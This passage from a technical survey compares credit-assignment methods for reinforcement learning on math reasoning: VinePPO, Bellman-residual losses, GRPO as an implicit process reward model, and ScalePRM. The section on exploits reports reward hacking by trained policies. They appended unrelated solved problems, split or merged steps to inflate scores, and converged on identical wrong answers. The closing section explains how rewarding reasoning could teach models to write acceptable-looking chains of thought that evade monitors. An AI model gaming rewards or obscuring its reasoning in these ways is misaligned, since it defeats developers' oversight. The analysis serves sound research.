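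In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) found a different explanation, that the value network predicts success rates poorly. They compared its predictions with the true success rates, which they measured by running 256 rollouts from each of many partial solutions. For most of the training, the network identified the best of five sampled next steps only slightly more often than chance. It also became less accurate towards the end of a solution, where the text is less like its training data.

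VinePPO replaces the network with rollouts. From the start of each reasoning step, the policy writes nine completions and the answer key grades them. The share that succeed is the estimated value V̂, and the advantage of a step is

Â = V̂(after the step) − V̂(before the step),

with the actual reward in place of the first term at the end of the solution. All tokens in a step share this advantage. The auxiliary completions serve only to estimate values, and the policy doesn't train on them directly.

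The researchers trained models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH. They gave every method 64 training solutions per problem and tuned the settings for PPO. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy in all four combinations of model and dataset, ahead of PPO, GRPO and three other methods, and its lead was larger on the harder MATH problems. VinePPO also did better on new problems than other methods with the same accuracy on the training problems.

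| Comparison with PPO on MATH | 1.1-billion model | 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Time per update | up to 5 times as long | up to 2 times as long |
| Updates needed to match PPO's best accuracy | 9 times fewer | 2.8 times fewer |
| Total time to match it | 3.0 times less | 1.51 times less |

Advantage estimates from nine rollouts are about as rough as those from eight in the previous section, and their error is far too large to label a single step as correct or incorrect. The estimates still work for a policy gradient because they are equally likely to be too high or too low, so their errors average out over thousands of steps, unlike those of a biased value network. Accuracy was lower with one or three rollouts than with nine, but both worked reasonably well.

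VinePPO uses no human step labels, so its gains over GRPO and PPO show that a shortage of such labels was not what held these methods back. The gains don't completely isolate the effect of the algorithm, because a ten-step solution requires about 90 extra graded completions, which the budget of 64 solutions per problem doesn't count. For a developer with an automatic grader, total time is the fairer measure, and VinePPO did better on that too. But the 90 extra labels matter when asking whether a fixed set of outcome labels contains enough information. The same caveat applies to the reinforcement-learning gains that Setlur and colleagues reported, since they trained their verifier on rollouts.

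The compute required also rises quickly with solution length. If completions are as long as the text they replace, nine rollouts from each step amount to about 50 full solutions for ten steps and about 450 for 100 steps. Better credit assignment is therefore most valuable on long agent tasks, where rollouts also take the most compute, even if the environment allows restarts.

### Assigning credit inside the loss

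*Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) proposes a way to assign credit without extra rollouts. It relies on the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the value of the state it leads to. When a language model adds a step to its text, the next state is certain, so the best achievable values satisfy

Q(s_h, a_h) = r_h + V(s_{h+1}).

Adding this up over a whole solution gives the sum of the step rewards on one side, which is just the outcome R. The learner can therefore choose its value estimates to minimise

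( Σ_h [Q(s_h, a_h) − V(s_{h+1})] − R )²,

without ever seeing an individual r_h. (The full method adds a regularisation term.) Since Q(s_h, a_h) − V(s_h) is the advantage, the sum in this formula equals V(s₁) plus the advantages of all the steps. The learner is looking for step advantages that add up to the observed outcomes, much as the learner in the ten-step game looked for step rewards that matched the totals.

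In the bakery problem, suppose some solutions reach 33 dollars and others fail after a wrong subtraction. Both kinds begin with "6 × 12 = 72", so blaming the multiplication would worsen the fit on the successful ones, and the blame has to go to the subtraction or a later step. If no solution recovers from the wrong subtraction, it is impossible to tell from the outcomes which of these steps is at fault. This ambiguity does little harm, because a solution that avoids the wrong subtraction also avoids the steps that follow from it.

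The older form of this method compares values one step at a time and needs the reward for each step. In environments with random transitions, it also needs two independent samples of the next state for every action. For text, the whole-trajectory loss removes the need for step rewards. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026), which applies the new method to arithmetic, credits the loss with removing the need for two samples, but that requirement is already trivial for text because adding the same token to the same text always gives the same result. The arithmetic version trains on one solution per problem and has no value network, whereas GRPO needs a group of solutions to compute its baseline.

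Chen and colleagues use the same identity in their theory of learners that gather their own data. Their general algorithm requires an impractical optimisation in every round, but when transitions are deterministic, as they are for text, they can replace it with a simpler one based on these residuals and keep similar guarantees. This removes one computational difficulty, but it doesn't improve coverage of long texts, and training a large network on the simpler loss can still fail.

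### Step rewards hidden in GRPO

GRPO does more step-level credit assignment than its formula suggests. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) proved that GRPO's objective is identical to one with a certain kind of step reward. The proof depends on solutions in the same group that begin with the same words.

Suppose a group contains six solutions to the bakery problem, all starting with the same line, "6 × 12 = 72 rolls." Three then subtract correctly and succeed, and three write "72 − 50 = 32" and fail, so the average reward is 0.5.

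| Shared text | Solutions that contain it | Their average reward | Difference from group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 12 = 72 | 6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 72 − 50 = 22 | 3 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 72 − 50 = 32 | 3 | 0 | −0.5 |

GRPO raises the probability of the multiplication three times and lowers it three times. These updates cancel exactly because the tokens and the text before them are the same in all six solutions. The net effect is as if a PRM had given each shared passage the average reward of the solutions that contain it. That average is a rollout estimate of the passage's value, and GRPO gets it without extra sampling because the other solutions in the group act as the rollouts.

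This implicit PRM is less precise than VinePPO's advantages because it compares each passage with the average for the whole problem rather than with the value just before the passage. In the failed solutions, the valid division "32 ÷ 2 = 16" therefore also receives −0.5, even though the mistake happened earlier. VinePPO would give it a weight near zero.

The equivalence holds when GRPO averages over all tokens in the group, as common software does, and makes one update per batch of solutions. The theorem is an identity, so it doesn't change how well GRPO performs. How much it matters in practice depends on how much text the solutions share. In a training run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, only 12 of 6,700 groups of six solutions had no shared text, and none of 1,100 groups of 36 did, though a few shared tokens were enough to count. The overlap grew substantially as the model's accuracy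 levelled off, so the implicit step rewards were richest late in training, when the policy had become more repetitive.

Sullivan and Koller also describe a flaw in GRPO, which gives a passage that occurs in three solutions three times the influence of one that occurs once. Suppose three solutions share an opening, and one earns the highest reward in the group while the other two earn nothing. If their average reward is below the group's, GRPO makes the shared opening less likely, which also makes the best solution less likely. Their modified version, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of solutions that share it.

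Two small models were trained with each version for 1,000 updates and tested on five mathematics benchmarks. Some runs included a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

| Model | Drift penalty | Before training | GRPO | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | no | 51.8% | 48.4% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | yes | 51.8% | 53.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | no | 8.1% | 8.4% | 10.0% |
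| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | yes | 8.1% | 10.0% | 9.7% |

On average, the modified runs also reached more than 10% higher validation accuracy in less than half as many updates, with about ten seconds of extra computation per run. These gains required no new labels, so they are further evidence that the usual way of using outcomes wastes some of the information in them. The evidence is modest, however. One benchmark has only 30 problems, and part of the difference in the first row comes from ordinary GRPO making the model worse.

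Whether the frequency effect is a flaw in credit assignment is also debatable. The policy gradient is an average over what the policy currently writes, so a passage it writes three times as often should count three times as much. Dividing by the count gives rare passages extra influence, which encourages exploration, but the update no longer follows the gradient of the expected reward. Dividing by the count helped in a small artificial test where the best of 16 paths was surrounded by neighbours with negative rewards. In one configuration, GRPO never produced the best path in the last 50 updates, while λ-GRPO produced it 75% of the time.

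### A learned judge against the answer key

The methods above all infer step credit from final answers. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) instead used outside judgement and compared it with an answer key. A 32-billion-parameter model checked every step of a solution 16 times without seeing the right answer, and a majority vote decided each step's label. The researchers trained 14-billion-parameter PRMs on about 63,000 examples labelled this way. One version writes a verdict on each step and then on the whole solution. Another also explains each verdict before giving it.

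The majority-vote labels were fairly good, matching the researchers' own annotations on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. With a single check, showing the checker the right answer raised the trained PRM's score on ProcessBench from 63.9 to 66.4. The majority vote did slightly better without the answer, at 67.5. The researchers explain that a checker who knows the answer tends to approve faulty steps when the result is right and reject sound ones when it is wrong.

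They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on 17,000 problems. With the explaining PRM as the reward, it averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when the reward came from the answer key. This gain doesn't show that step rewards beat outcome rewards, because the 47.4% run used only an outcome reward. The PRM gave a final yes or no after reading the steps, and GRPO applied that single reward equally to every token.

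The same study also tried rewards that differ between steps. One, called Selective Advantage, starts from the usual GRPO weight and sets it to zero for correct steps in failed solutions and for incorrect steps in successful ones. In the bakery solution, it would discourage the subtraction but not the multiplication. The averages below are for three of the benchmarks, MATH-500 and two years of AIME.

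| Source of the reward | Same weight for all tokens? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model that gives only a final verdict (ORM) | yes | 33.5% |
| PRM without explanations, final verdict | yes | 34.0% |
| Answer key | yes | 38.0% |
| PRM with explanations, final verdict | yes | 41.1% |
| PRM with explanations, step rewards blended in | no | 41.2% |
| PRM with explanations, Selective Advantage | no | 44.0% |

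In this comparison, step rewards beat rewards based on the answer key by six points. About half of that lead came from the PRM's final verdict and half from applying its verdicts step by step. Judging steps before the final verdict made almost no difference by itself (34.0% against 33.5%), but results improved when the PRM also wrote out its reasons.

The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because the averages don't match the study's own table of scores. In the table, the same three benchmarks average 42.4% for the answer key, 42.1% for the PRM without explanations and 45.1% for the PRM with them. The methods rank in the same order either way, but the PRM without explanations is almost level with the answer key in the table and four points behind it in the reported averages. Single AIME scores also rest on 30 problems, so the 2024 lead of the PRM with explanations, 30.0% to 26.7%, is a difference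 of one problem. It also leads by 26.7% to 22.7% in averages over 16 attempts per problem, which are more reliable.

If the lead is real, it is partly informational. Checking against the answer key accepts any solution with the right final answer, while the PRM can reject one whose reasoning is faulty. The PRM's labels also transferred information from a 32-billion-parameter model to a 7-billion-parameter policy. Isolating the effect of the reward's form requires comparing step rewards with a single verdict from the same judge. In the last three rows of the table, which make this comparison, one of the two ways of using step rewards gained three points and the other gained nothing.

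The study's main table also includes PRIME, a method by Cui and colleagues (2025) that uses the implicit rewards from the previous section during reinforcement learning. PRIME needs only outcome labels, and it averaged 43.6% on the six benchmarks, about the same as the 43.9% for the policy trained with the answer key. Rahman and colleagues took PRIME's scores from the PRIME paper, so the two policies' training differed in more than the reward.

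### How policies exploit step rewards

The study documents three ways in which policies raised their reward without solving more problems. In the first, the policy attempted the given problem, then added an unrelated problem that it could solve, along with the solution. The reward model gave a high score based on the added part. With both kinds of PRM, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 updates while accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero. The policy trained with the ORM also collapsed, but only after about 400 updates, so this weakness comes from using a learned reward model, with or without step labels. The researchers prevented this behavior by requiring exactly one final answer and no text after it.

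Step rewards created two further problems. One reward formula was

0.4 × (share of steps judged correct) + 0.6 × (final verdict).

A failed solution with one error in four steps earns 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 under this rule. If the policy splits the correct work into 19 small steps, the same error lowers the reward less and the solution earns 0.38. Policies learned to do this, and the solution to one problem grew from 19 steps at update 80 to 39 at update 270. Selective Advantage had a similar problem when it had no penalty on the number of steps, because the PRM missed more errors in longer solutions.

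When the formula instead divided each step's reward by the number of steps, policies packed the whole solution into a single step and collected the full reward if the PRM approved it. A penalty on the number of steps can discourage splitting, but any such rule makes the reward depend on formatting choices unrelated to the mathematics.

Another remedy is to score a solution by its worst step. The bakery solution from the first section had invented PRM scores of 0.98, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.60. Suppose the policy pads it with 16 true but useless statements that score 0.98 each.

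| How the step scores combine | Before padding | After padding |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.28 | 17.96 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.035 | 0.026 |
| Lowest score | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Padding gives the faulty solution a high score under the sum or the average, slightly lowers the product, and leaves the lowest step score unchanged. Using the lowest score as the reward also suits an all-success task, where one error spoils the result. But the reward then depends on whichever step the PRM scores worst. If the PRM wrongly marks 5% of correct steps as errors, a flawless 20-step solution has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Fewer steps mean fewer false alarms, so the policy still has a reason to merge steps under this rule.

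VinePPO and GRPO avoid these exploits because an answer key grades every solution and rollout. Padding doesn't change the chance of a right answer, so its advantage is about zero. Rewards that need no answer key did worse, even without a learned PRM. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded agreement among the policy's own 16 solutions, training went well for about 150 updates, but then the policy learned to write the same wrong answer every time. DeepSeek's researchers had a similar problem with the learned models of human preferences they used outside mathematics. They limited these rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 updates in the second stage of reinforcement learning, because with more updates the policy could learn to exploit them.

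### Keeping the reasoning useful for monitoring

Some developers have a reason to avoid step rewards even if they improve performance. People and automated monitors can read a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, to look for signs of deception or cheating. If training rewards reasoning that looks acceptable, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning while still behaving badly, and monitors could miss it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI states that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. This policy is in tension with an argument by Lightman and colleagues, also at OpenAI, that rewarding steps people endorse has a negative alignment tax, meaning that it makes a model both safer and more capable. Their argument assumes that the written steps are the reasoning that produces the answer,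 but the monitoring concern is that rewarding those steps could weaken that connection. Not all developers have hidden the reasoning from graders. The safety reward model in *DeepSeek-R1* read the reasoning as well as the final response, and another reward favoured reasoning in a single language, which made it easier to read but slightly lowered performance. Hiding the reasoning from graders rules out human step labels and learned PRMs as rewards, including ScalePRM's single verdict, because they all require a judge to read the steps. It still allows GRPO, VinePPO and trajectory-level Bellman methods, which assign credit to steps using only the grade of the final answer.
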